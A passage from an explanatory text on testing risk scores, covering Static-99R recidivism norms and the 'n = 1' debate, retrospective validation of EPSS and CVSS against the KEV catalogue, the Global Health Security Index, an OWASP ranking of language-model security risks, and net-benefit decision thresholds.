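The ratios of 3.8 and 2.3 come from smoothed curves. The raw counts, which are much noisier, give ratios of 6.1 in the routine samples and 1.4 in the high-risk samples, where only 11 recidivists had a score of 2. The difference between the two groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

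Percentiles also depend on the group. A score of 6 is at the 94th percentile among men with a sexual offence in general, but only at about the 75th in the high-risk samples. The Swiss advice to rely on percentiles avoids the problem of unstable rates, but an evaluator still has to specify the comparison group. The order of the scores carries over best, since men with higher scores generally had higher reoffending rates in both groups.

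### New norms and the VRAG-R

The routine rates in the table come from Lee and Hanson's update, which used 12 samples with 7,244 men. For a score of 6, it lowered the five-year rate from 20.5% in the 2016 norms to 17.6%, and for a score of 2, from 5.6% to 4.6%. The effect of each extra point varied across these routine samples no more than expected by chance, but the base rates differed significantly. So a prison system that chooses carefully between routine and high-risk norms may still get the wrong rate.

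Lee and Hanson think the update is too small to change many decisions, since the choice of reference group has a larger effect. They recommend the routine norms unless there is a strong reason to use the others, and say the choice makes relatively little difference at scores of 6 or more. That is true of the ratio between the two rates, which falls from 2.5 at a score of 2 to 1.5 at a score of 6. But the gap in percentage points is wider at 6 (8.1) than at 2 (6.7), and falls below 3 points only at a score of 9.

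They also call for tests of whether the norms, especially the ten-year ones, match recidivism in new samples. The ten-year routine norms come from a sample of 1,599 men, of whom 186 reoffended. The 20-year figures are projections, based on evidence that the yearly risk falls steadily for as long as a man commits no new sexual offence.

The high-risk norms are weaker still, since their five-year rates are based on 860 men. Elwood, Kelley and Mund (2017), in *The 2015 Static-99R*, objected that an earlier revision had dropped one large sample, from Bridgewater, which made the group much smaller and widened the confidence intervals. They published alternative tables that restored it. An evaluator who decides that a man belongs with the high-risk group may therefore still have to choose which studies make up that group.

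There is less evidence about the rates of other tools than about those of Static-99R. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide-Revised (VRAG-R) estimates the risk of violent reoffending. A 2026 meta-analysis pooled 15 studies of it, with 3,932 participants in total. The AUC was 0.71 for reoffending of any kind, 0.72 for violent offences and 0.65 for sexual ones. The results for violent and sexual offences varied between studies no more than would be expected by chance. Only two of the 15 studies reported a test of calibration, so the meta-analysis gives no pooled result on whether the tool's percentages were right. The evidence supports using the VRAG-R to rank people by their risk of violence, but its forecasts are largely untested.

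### The n = 1 argument

So far the rates have described groups, but a court has one man in front of it. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that a group's rate is almost no use for judging one of its members. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, sets out their argument and the debate that followed. It began with a standard formula by Wilson for the 95% confidence interval around an observed rate:

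[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. In the routine samples, 61 of the 332 men with a score of 6 reoffended, so *p* is 0.184. With *n* at 332, the interval runs from 15% to 23%. (The workbook's interval, 15.8% to 19.6%, is narrower because its curve also uses the men with other scores.)

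Hart, Michie and Cooke reasoned that a statement about one person should use a sample size of 1. The interval then runs from 1% to 86% for a score of 6 and from 0% to 81% for a score of 2, so the two scores look almost indistinguishable. They applied this method to the original Static-99 and to the VRAG, the predecessor of the VRAG-R, and concluded that the margins of error made the individual estimates "virtually meaningless".

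Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the substitution makes no sense. The *n* in the formula is the number of people whose outcomes produced the rate, which is 332, and it does not change when someone applies the rate to one more man. A sample of one could not have produced a rate of 18.4%, because one man either reoffends or does not.

The critics' own example shows the mistake. A player draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%, but with *n* at 1 the formula gives an interval from 12% to 99%. Hart, Michie and Cooke took this to mean that the player cannot be confident of winning or losing. That is true, but the 75% chance already expresses it. The 75% itself is not in doubt, because the contents of the deck are known. The interval would suit a player who didn't know the contents and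 had to estimate the chance from one draw, though one draw can only give an observed rate of 0% or 100%, not 75%.

Later versions of the argument used logistic regression. In one, Hart and Cooke took four items from another tool, calculated a risk for each of 90 men with a sexual offence, and found that the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Mossman answers that a larger dataset gives narrower intervals. The Static-99R norms support him, since the five-year intervals for scores of 5, 6 and 7 in the routine samples do not overlap. The overlap Hart and Cooke found is therefore good evidence that their sample was too small.

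Confidence intervals can be useful in decisions about one person. Suppose a prison service gives intensive supervision to anyone with a five-year risk above 25%. Under the routine norms, the whole interval for a score of 6 is below 25%, so better data on men with that score would be unlikely to change the decision. Under the high-risk norms, the estimate is 25.7% and the interval is 21.5% to 30.3%, so the decision could well be wrong. Mossman and Sellke argue that it is still sensible to decide by whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

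### Betting on pennies

Mossman uses a story about two sisters to show that group data can guide a decision about a single case. Mary and Kathy inherit nine jars of pennies. Each jar holds some pennies from the Denver mint and some from Philadelphia. Every evening their brother draws pennies from the jars, tells the sisters which jar each one came from, and later puts it back. Before he reveals a penny's mint, one sister names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the penny is from Denver. The other then chooses whether to buy the ticket or sell it.

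This rule makes it costly to name a price that differs from one's honest estimate. If Mary thinks that 17% of the pennies in a jar come from Denver, her best price is 17 cents. If she names a higher price, Kathy can expect to profit by selling her the ticket, and if she names a lower one, by buying it from her.

After 618 draws, the sisters have a good idea of what most of the jars contain. Each jar stands for one of the VRAG's nine risk categories, and Mossman took the results from the same follow-up of violent offenders that Hart, Michie and Cooke had used. About 17% of the 111 pennies drawn from jar 4 were Denver pennies. Neither sister can predict the next penny, but they don't need to in order to price a ticket on it. Someone who accepted the n = 1 argument would conclude that the next penny from this jar could be almost anything, and might price the ticket at 50 cents. Mary would gladly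 sell at that price, because she would gain about 33 cents a ticket on average.

The sisters disagree about some of the prices even though they have seen the same draws. Kathy has heard that Denver pennies became steadily rarer as their aunt filled the jars over the years, so she fits a single trend to all nine jars. Mary has not heard this and treats each jar separately. Kathy puts jar 4's share of Denver pennies between 16% and 24% and thinks a 17-cent ticket on it is a bargain. Mary also adjusts the observed rates. Jar 1 has produced no Denver pennies in 11 draws, but she prices its ticket at about 4 cents because 11 draws are too few to show that the jar has none.

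If all we know about a man is that he has a Static-99R score of 6 and comes from a population like the routine samples, his probability of reoffending within five years is about 18%. The ranking is also informative about individuals. If we pair a man who scored 6 with a man who scored 2 from that population, neither will reoffend within five years in 79% of pairs. In the pairs where exactly one does, it will be the man with the 6 about 82% of the time.

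Some readers may object to locking people up on the principles of rational betting. Mossman agrees, but regards this as a moral or legal objection to the confinement that does not affect whether the probability is sound.

### Choosing the jar

The statistical part of the criticism fails. A group's rate is a usable probability for a member of the group when nothing else is known about him, and the n = 1 intervals do not measure how reliable that probability is. But the penny story depends on the brother always saying which jar the penny came from, and Mossman acknowledges that nobody can do that for a defendant. People who publish norms in effect claim that their data are as relevant to each new man as the earlier draws are to the next penny, a claim Mossman calls questionable.

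The remaining criticism is that published confidence intervals leave out the largest source of error, which is uncertainty about which group a man belongs to. The interval for a score of 6 in the routine samples is about four percentage points wide. Moving the man to the high-risk group raises his estimate by eight points, well outside that interval. The interval reflects only how many men the researchers counted, so counting more men of the same kind would narrow it without showing whether this man is one of them.

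The men who share a score also differ from one another. One man could reach 6 with 3 points for prior sex offences and one each for unrelated, stranger and male victims. Another could reach it through the other items, with no points in common. Helmus and Thornton explain that a confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average rate for a score, not how alike the men with that score are. Mossman and Sellke reply that unspecified differences within a group should not affect a rational decision. That holds while the differences remain unknown, as with boiler B and its lost repair log, but if an evaluator can find out about them, they are a reason to look further before deciding.

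Where the law sets a threshold, the outcome of a case can depend on the choice of group and time horizon. Helmus notes that some US states allow a court to detain a man after his sentence if he is "more likely than not" to reoffend, which Washington, for example, takes to mean a probability above 50%. A score of 7 corresponds to a 23.7% chance of reoffending under the five-year routine norms and a 51.1% chance under the projected 20-year high-risk norms. She finds it ironic that one of the most restrictive decisions a court can make depends on the least reliable figure these scales provide.

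Leaving the choice of norms to an expert's impression would probably make predictions worse. Helmus describes a review that found three studies in which clinicians could override a score because of special features of the case, and in all three the overrides made the predictions less accurate. The workbook recommends a second structured assessment of the factors that Static-99R leaves out. In one of its examples, a man scores 6 on such a scale, close to the average of 7 in routine samples, so the evaluator uses the routine norms. In another, a man scores 30 on a different scale, close to the average of 27.2 in preselected groups, so the evaluator uses the high-risk norms.

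This lets readers check the choice, but it is still crude. Changeable problems vary by degree, but there are only two tables, so a small difference on the second scale can raise the estimate for a man who scores 6 from 17.6% to 25.7%. A prison system with enough of its own records could avoid the choice by recalibrating the score on the men it releases.

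## Checking a score against past events

A prison system that wants to test a score on its own population could score the men it releases this year and wait five years for the results. It could also take the men it released five years ago, score them from their files as they stood on the day of release, and count how many have reoffended since. The second method, retrospective validation, gives results immediately. But the people who run it already have the outcomes, which can leak into the test in ways that are hard to notice.

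### Setting up the test

If the water company wants to know whether its score would have picked out the mains that burst in 2025, it should settle every other detail of the check before counting how many the score picked out.

1. Freeze the inputs. Every score should use only what the records held on 31 December 2024. If an engineer repairing a burst in March finds signs of an old leak and adds it to the file, the score will seem to predict the burst using information that came from it.
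2. Fix the population. This is every main in service on that date, including those the company has since dug up. A list taken from today's records might leave out the mains that burst and needed replacing.
3. Fix the event and the horizon, such as a burst that cuts off supply between January and December 2025. If the company decides afterwards whether slow leaks count, it can choose the answer that flatters the score.
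4. Choose a rival score. Capturing 60% of the bursts is unimpressive if ranking the mains by age alone would have captured 65%.
5. Set the number of mains to select and a rule for ties. If the company can replace 50 mains and 80 share the top score, something other than the score has to choose between them.
6. Count the bursts among the mains that each score selected.

### EPSS and its 30-day forecast

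Software security is a good field for such tests because public archives show what its scores were on any past day. FIRST publishes both CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, and its obvious rival, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The model uses facts such as the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS categories and whether attack code is public, and FIRST updates the scores daily. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it is a 23% improvement on version 4.

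EPSS also comes with a percentile, so readers get both a forecast and a ranking. GitHub (2024), which shows both in its database of flaws, gives the example of a flaw at the 95th percentile with a 90.534% chance of exploitation. The two numbers are usually much further apart, because most flaws have a low probability of exploitation. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 113 flaws, in which a flaw at the 75th percentile had only a 17% chance.

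The probability also depends heavily on the horizon. Hellsten and colleagues were studying a reconstruction of the power-grid network that attackers shut down in Ukraine in 2015. Flaws in such equipment tend to have very low EPSS scores, so they stretched the forecast from 30 days to a year with this formula:

One-year probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

The median rose from 3% to 35%, but the order of the flaws stayed the same. The unrounded starting median must have been nearer 3.5%, since exactly 3% would give 31%.

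The formula assumes that the score stays constant and that each month's outcome is independent of the others. Hellsten and colleagues call the first assumption naive, and the second is probably wrong too. Suppose 100 flaws each have a 3% score because attackers exploit the same three every month and never the other 97, but nobody can tell in advance which three. Each flaw's chance of being exploited is then 3% over a year, the same as over a month, while the formula gives 31%.

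Real attacks seem to repeat in this way. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws every month. The US national database published only 29,004 new flaws in all of 2024, according to Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. Most of the flaws exploited in a given month must therefore be old ones that attackers keep using.

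A score can rise quickly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw with an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% about three weeks later. Anyone testing EPSS therefore has to specify which day's score they are using.

### CVSS against EPSS

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested EPSS and CVSS on flaws that entered the US national database between 17 March and 31 December 2025. They froze the inputs for each flaw at the end of the 30th day after publication, taking EPSS scores from archived daily files and reconstructing CVSS version 3 scores from the database's change history. They then checked whether CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue within the next 180 days. They removed flaws that the database had rejected and 92 that were already in KEV, leaving 38,368. From these, they selected the top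 5% by each score.

They repeated the test on flaws published in the first three months of 2026.

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each score selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV listings | 40 | 11 |
| Listings captured by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Listings captured by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Listings captured by neither | 21 | 6 |

Picking 5% at random would on average capture two of the 40 listings in 2025, so EPSS captured eight times as many as chance would, and CVSS two and a half times as many. Both still missed more than half of the listings.

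The small number of events limits what either result can show. In 2025, EPSS alone captured 14 listings and CVSS alone captured three. If the two scores were equally good and the listings were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo report no such test, because related flaws may enter the catalogue together. In early 2026, CVSS alone captured two listings and EPSS alone captured one, far too few to favour either score.

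Some of EPSS's lead over CVSS in 2025 came from missing data. EPSS covered every flaw, but 6,750 had no usable CVSS score on day 30, and Martinuz and Ceravolo ranked those last. When they used only flaws with both scores, EPSS captured 12 of 34 listings and CVSS still captured five.

The number of listings that CVSS captures also depends on who assigned the scores. In 2025, the database's own analysts scored only about a fifth of all flaws, while other organisations, such as software vendors, scored 63%. When Martinuz and Ceravolo left out the scores from other organisations, the number of listings captured fell from five to one for 2025 and from four to none for early 2026.

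### Ties at the cutoff

CVSS has only 101 possible values, and in both periods its cutoff fell among flaws that scored 9.8. In 2025, 241 flaws scored higher, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, so the tie rule determined 87% of the CVSS list. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided to take the earliest published flaws first, but another reasonable rule would have produced a very different list.

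To see how much the choice of tie rule matters, they calculated the fewest and the most listings that CVSS could have captured under any such rule. Let *a* be the number of flaws above the tie that were later listed, *T* the number of tied flaws, *q* the number of tied flaws that were later listed, and *r* the number of places left to fill.

The luckiest rule gives places to the later listings first. It captures all *q* of them, or *r* if there are fewer places than that:

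Most = *a* + min(*r*, *q*)

The unluckiest rule gives places to the other *T* − *q* tied flaws first. It captures a later listing only if there are places left when those run out:

Fewest = *a* + max(0, *r* − (*T* − *q*))

| | *a* | *T* | *q* | *r* | Fewest | Most | EPSS captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 | 3,743 | 6 | 1,678 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | 1,434 | 4 | 589 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

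The result for 2025 holds, because even the most favorable tie-breaking rule would have captured only nine KEV listings, compared with 16 for EPSS. EPSS also has ties, but they involve few flaws. In 2025, seven flaws were tied for its last three places, and none of them later entered KEV.

In early 2026, CVSS could have captured from one to five KEV listings, depending on how ties in its scores were broken. It captured four, and EPSS captured three. CVSS came out ahead because tied flaws were taken in order of publication, and its places ran out among those published on 11 February. Three of the four tied flaws that later entered KEV were published before that date, and the fourth was published in March. If the places had gone to tied flaws at random, CVSS would have captured 2.6 listings on average. It would have beaten EPSS about 19% of the time, matched it 35% and lost 46%.

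These bounds show how other tie rules would have changed the result with the same 40 or 11 listings. They are not confidence intervals, and another year would bring different listings. The 2025 result also depends on how many flaws are selected. With 10% selected, EPSS captured 20 listings and CVSS could have captured at most nine. With 1% selected, EPSS captured eight, and CVSS could have captured more under a favorable tie rule.

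### What a capture test can show

The 2025 result is good evidence for using EPSS rather than CVSS to rank flaws by their chance of entering KEV, but it doesn't test whether the EPSS probabilities are right, since halving them all would leave the list of selected flaws unchanged. The test also counted KEV entries within 180 days, whereas EPSS forecasts exploitation within 30. A calibration check would have to compare the forecasts with attacks over the next 30 days.

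Koscinski and colleagues come closer to judging the forecast, but they draw too strong a conclusion. They looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in KEV and found that only 19.9% had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool".

A perfectly calibrated forecast could give the same result. Suppose a forecast correctly gives 10,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation each and another 80 flaws a 60% chance each. On average, attackers would exploit 200 of the 10,000 and 48 of the 80, so only 19% of the exploited flaws would have had a forecast above 50%. Koscinski and colleagues looked only at flaws that ended up in KEV, but calibration also depends on the flaws that did not. Their figures do show that a security team that waits for a score of 50% will miss most of the flaws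 that end up in KEV.

CVSS has been credited with giving high scores to exploited flaws. Of 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 were in KEV, a catalog of flaws known to have been exploited, and 12 of those 13 scored 7 or more. But more than half of all 600 flaws also scored 7 or more, so the result is only weak evidence that CVSS ranks exploited flaws above others.

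A score that fails a capture test on many well-recorded events is a poor way to choose which items to act on, though its probabilities may be right on average. Scores can also rank well despite failing a calibration test, as the Reddit model did.

### When scores disagree with each other

Comparing two scores with each other is easier than checking either against past events, because it needs no data on outcomes. Koscinski and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the Microsoft flaws: CVSS, EPSS, an Exploitability Index based on a flaw's description and its product's history, and SSVC, a decision tree of the kind that Spring, Householder and colleagues proposed. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. In the 2025 test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, the CVSS and EPSS lists of 1,919 flaws had 268 in common.

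Koscinski and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. They sorted each system's scores into bands of equal width, such as 0–10% for EPSS and 0–1 for CVSS, and found a kappa between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems.

Kappa is the wrong measure for comparing rankings, because it can be 0 even when two scores put items in the same order. For example, the high and low forecasts for the ten water mains rank them identically, but if we sort both forecasts into the same bands of ten percentage points, no main falls in the same band under both, and kappa is 0. Rank correlations are more informative because they compare only the order. By that measure, Koscinski and colleagues found a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

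Hellsten and colleagues also found a moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS. But EPSS had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a private score from the defence company Lockheed Martin that also concerns attacks. This pattern makes sense because CVSS measures severity and the other two measure likelihood, but it doesn't show whether any of the three scores is right.

### Outcomes that leak into the score

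A comparison with past events can fail as a test if those events were used to produce the score. IronMiner's makers fitted it to predict which flaws are in KEV, and Hellsten and colleagues report that it correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in KEV. Unless Lockheed Martin kept some entries out of the fitting, that figure shows how well the model reproduces the entries it was fitted to. Koscinski and colleagues' test of SSVC has a similar problem. One SSVC input is whether attackers are already using a flaw, and the researchers answered yes if the flaw was in KEV. They then used KEV to check how SSVC treated exploited flaws.

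The leak can also come from when someone reads the score. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) propose prioritising flaws that have a CVSS score of at least 7 and either appear in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. They tested the rule on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023, of which security companies had reported 90 as exploited in that period. The rule caught 85.6% of the 90 while flagging far fewer flaws than CVSS alone.

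But the test used EPSS scores and the KEV catalogue from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period. If attackers had used a flaw in June 2022, CISA could have listed it and its EPSS score could have risen long before that date. The 85.6% therefore measures how well the rule recognises attacks that have already begun. Security teams need to recognise those too, but the test doesn't show how many attacks the rule would have predicted.

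### Events that nobody recorded

Shimizu and Hashimoto also compare their results with earlier research on EPSS that used a different record of attacks. In the earlier research, 82.0% of the exploited flaws had an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and 5.9% were in KEV. In theirs, the figures were 48.9% and 86.7%. The EPSS versions and the periods may have differed, but the KEV gap is so large that it must come mainly from which attacks each record included. Security companies and CISA tend to write about the same prominent cases.

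KEV is an incomplete record of attacks. It had 1,226 entries when Koscinski and colleagues used it, while EPSS's builders see about ten times as many exploited flaws in a single month. If KEV misses attacks at random, a comparison of two rankings is still fair, though less precise. But accurate probability forecasts will look too high when tested against it, by a factor of ten if it records one in ten exploited flaws. If KEV's compilers look harder at flaws that already have a high score, the comparison of rankings is biased too.

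The Global Health Security Index shows how much it can matter to check a score against events. It scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It first appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19, so its makers could not have tuned it to the pandemic. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both reported some of the highest death tolls of the pandemic's first year.

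Early studies compared the index with official counts. Aitken and colleagues (*Journal of Infection*, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had a heavier burden of COVID-19, the opposite of what the index should show. But countries with good laboratories and death registers count more of their cases and deaths. They also tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people.

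Differences in age and unrecorded deaths can make two equally good responses look very different. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else, in two countries that handle it equally well. If 20% of people in one country are over 65 and 5% in the other, their death rates are 0.24% and about 0.10%. If the older country records all its deaths but the younger one records only a quarter, the younger country's official rate is about 0.024%, and the older country appears to have done about ten times worse.

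In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems. They replaced official counts with estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower mortality. This is better evidence than the early studies because it compares the index with a closer measure of the harm it is about. But some of the researchers had helped to develop the index, they chose the corrections after the outcomes were known, and excess deaths in countries without good registers are estimates from a model.

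The later result gives some support to the index as a ranking, at least on average across many countries. Neither result tests it as a forecast, because the index did not include a predicted number of deaths for each score.

### Expert rankings of language-model risks

OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two of the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), compares the expert vote behind the list with records of real incidents. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents from public databases into the same 20 categories or marked them as irrelevant, and a statistical model corrected the counts for sorting errors.

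The two rankings agreed only weakly. Across the 17 risks measurable from the data, weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with both no agreement and fairly good agreement. This result is too uncertain to support or refute the experts' ranking.

The largest differences between the expert vote and the incident data have plausible explanations. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, came first in the vote but 12th in the incident data. Misinformation came 13th in the vote but second in the incident data, partly because the databases include many news reports about deepfakes. The experts ranked the poisoning of an AI system's stored memory fourth, but there were almost no incidents because the threat is new.

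The comparison also falls short of a retrospective test. The practitioners could have known about many of the incidents when they voted, so the comparison doesn't show whether they can predict new ones. They voted on importance, which includes severity, while the data measure how often incidents occur. And the sorting was unreliable for some risks. Labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection but only 13% of the time for weaknesses in the databases that models search.

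Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust, because none of the four language models they tested improved on the original sorting. Three of the four had taken part in that sorting. The result gives some support to the incident ranking, which depends on the sorting, but not to the vote, which would have been the same whichever model sorted the incidents.

OWASP's August 2026 list gives the expert vote a weight of 75% and the incident data 25%. Testing the list against the same incidents will show more agreement than the experts achieved on their own, because the incidents helped set the order. A fair test will need incidents from after the list's publication.

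### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because developers defend against it. If so, the experts' warning helped prevent the incidents that would have confirmed it.

The water company could run into the same problem. In the earlier example, mains A, C and F burst during the year, and the ranking had an AUC of 0.81. Suppose the company had used the score to choose which mains to replace, and had replaced A, B and C in January. Only F would then have burst. F ranks above four of the nine other mains, so the AUC would have been 0.44, which is worse than chance. The high forecast would also have looked three times too high, with three expected bursts and one actual burst. The score would have tested badly as both a ranking and a forecast because the company had used it to prevent bursts.

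Leaving out the replaced mains helps only a little. Among the other seven, the AUC is 0.67 and the high forecast is about 1.5 bursts, which is closer to the actual number. But this tests the score only on the mains the company was least worried about.

Precautions can also make a score look better than it is. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively and most had recovered. The model could pass a retrospective test of both its ranking and its probabilities, since past patients with asthma did have low death rates. But a doctor who sent new patients with asthma home because of their low scores would withhold the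 care that had kept the death rate low.

QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins, has a milder version of this fault. It estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored statins that people started taking during those years. Some people may therefore have a low score because similar patients later started taking statins. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins needs to know the patient's risk without them.

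Adding treatment to the model as an input does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a model from New Zealand, includes whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has certain test results, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15% if she takes the medication and 11% if she doesn't. The medication is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Doctors prescribe it to people who already have health problems, some of which the model leaves out.

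Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment a forecast assumes, such as "the risk if this patient does not start statins". To test such a forecast, researchers need to know who received the treatment and why. A randomised trial makes this easier because chance decides who is treated at the start, though trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. The water company could run a similar trial by replacing a random half of 200 high-scoring mains and counting the bursts in the other half.

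## Which decisions need a ranking and which need a probability

If the water company can afford to replace only three of its ten mains, and the mains are otherwise alike, it needs only the ranking. It would replace the same three whether the top main has a 60% chance of bursting or a 9% chance. A security team that can fix 50 flaws a week is in the same position. Top-k capture tests a score for this use, provided that ties at the cutoff don't leave the choice to chance.

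A company that wants to inspect every main worth inspecting, rather than a fixed number, has to compare the cost of each inspection with the loss it would prevent. That loss depends on how likely the main is to burst.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an inspection costs £1,000, a burst costs £100,000, and an inspection prevents half of that loss on average. If *p* is the probability of a burst without an inspection, the expected saving is *p* × ½ × £100,000, or £50,000 × *p*. The inspection pays when this is more than £1,000, so *p* must be above 2%. In general, it pays to act when:

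*p* > cost of acting ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

UCSF writes the same rule as *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *C* is the regret of treating someone who would have been fine and *B* is the regret of failing to treat someone who has the event. Here *C* is the £1,000 wasted on inspecting a sound main, and *B* is £49,000, the £50,000 an inspection saves minus its £1,000 cost. The threshold is again 1,000/50,000, or 2%.

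Under the high forecast, all ten mains have at least a 10% chance of bursting, so all are above the 2% threshold. Under the low forecast, A to E are above it, F is exactly on it, and G to J are below. A third engineer might think even the low forecast is ten times too high. A's chance would then be 0.9%, and no main would be worth inspecting. All three engineers rank the mains in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking whether even A is worth inspecting.

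The company may be able to decide without knowing which of the first two forecasts is right. If the low one is right, inspecting A to E gains £7,250 on average and inspecting all ten mains gains £5,000. If the high one is right, the average gains are £103,500 and £140,000. Inspecting all ten would therefore cost the company £2,250 if the low forecast is right, while inspecting only A to E would cost it £36,500 if the high one is right, so it should inspect them all unless it is very confident in the low forecast. It doesn't need to know whether A's chance is 9% or 60%, because both are far above the threshold.

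### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how well a set of forecasts works with a given threshold. A true positive is someone whose forecast reaches the threshold and who has the event. A false positive is someone whose forecast reaches it but who doesn't. If *t* is the threshold and *N* is the number of people:

Net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last term weights false positives against true positives. A doctor whose threshold for giving chemotherapy is a 25% risk of relapse accepts three unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one, so each false positive cancels a third of a true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

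The table applies the formula to the laboratories' forecasts for the high, middle and low thirds of UCSF's 300 invented cancer patients. The 25% column follows UCSF's calculation, and the 12% column assumes a milder treatment.

| Forecasts used | Threshold 25% | Threshold 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Bleakhaus (50%, 35%, 20%) | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| PolyANA (25%, 10%, 5%) | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| AgnoSIA (20% for everyone) | 0.000 | 0.095 |
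| Treat everyone | −0.062 | 0.095 |
| Observed rates (33%, 17%, 11%) | 0.036 | 0.098 |

PolyANA's score of 0.036 is equivalent to treating 3.6 of every 100 patients correctly and none unnecessarily. Bleakhaus scores 0 at the 25% threshold because its forecasts also put the middle third above the threshold, and the 150 false positives cancel the 50 true positives. At the 12% threshold, Bleakhaus scores higher because only PolyANA's forecasts leave the middle third untreated.

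At a 25% threshold, decisions based on PolyANA's forecasts are as good as decisions based on the observed rates. All its forecasts are too low, but the errors don't move any group across that threshold. Someone who will only ever use one threshold therefore needs to know only which side of it each item is on, while forecasts published for many users with different thresholds need to be accurate across the whole range.

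If a share *q* of the people given a forecast of *q* have the event, treating them raises net benefit when *q* is above the treatment threshold and lowers it when *q* is below. So forecasts that match the event rate at every value can't do worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Chi and Birbil (2026) credit this result to Van Calster and colleagues in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. They add that a model can be calibrated overall and still lead to poor decisions if its estimates are imprecise near the threshold. Their method chooses a score's whole-number weights to maximise net benefit over a set of thresholds.

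Real scores can fail this test too. UCSF describes a study in which Collins and Altman compared risk models on more than two million patients in British general practice. One model, a version of the Framingham equation for heart disease, overestimated risk. Its net benefit was negative at high thresholds, where doctors would have done better to treat nobody than to follow it.

### When the riskiest item is not the best one to treat

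Even with a fixed budget, the item at the top of a risk ranking may not be the one that would benefit most from action. Suppose the company can reline one main. Main A has a 60% chance of bursting, but the cause is shifting ground, and a new lining would prevent only one such burst in 20. Main E has a 30% chance of bursting because of corrosion, and a lining would prevent half of those bursts. Relining A would prevent 0.03 bursts on average, while relining E would prevent 0.15, five times as many.

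The company should rank the mains by expected saving, which is the probability of a burst times the share of bursts prevented times the loss. Doubling or halving every probability would leave that order unchanged, so the company needs only the ratios between the probabilities, but their order is not enough. Suppose a lining works equally well everywhere, but a burst at J would do ten times as much damage as one at A. The two engineers' forecasts rank the mains' risks in the same order. Under the high forecast, A is six times as likely to burst as J, so J should be relined first. Under the low forecast, A is 22.5 times as likely, so A should be relined first.

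The company would need a randomised trial to learn what share of failures a lining would prevent. The trial might also show that this share is lowest for the mains in the worst condition.

### A fair score that gives an unfair ranking

When people are ranked for a fixed number of places, it also matters who gets them. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call a risk score fair if it is about equally informative for every group, with similar calibration and discrimination across groups. They argue that ranking people by such a score can still allocate places unfairly.

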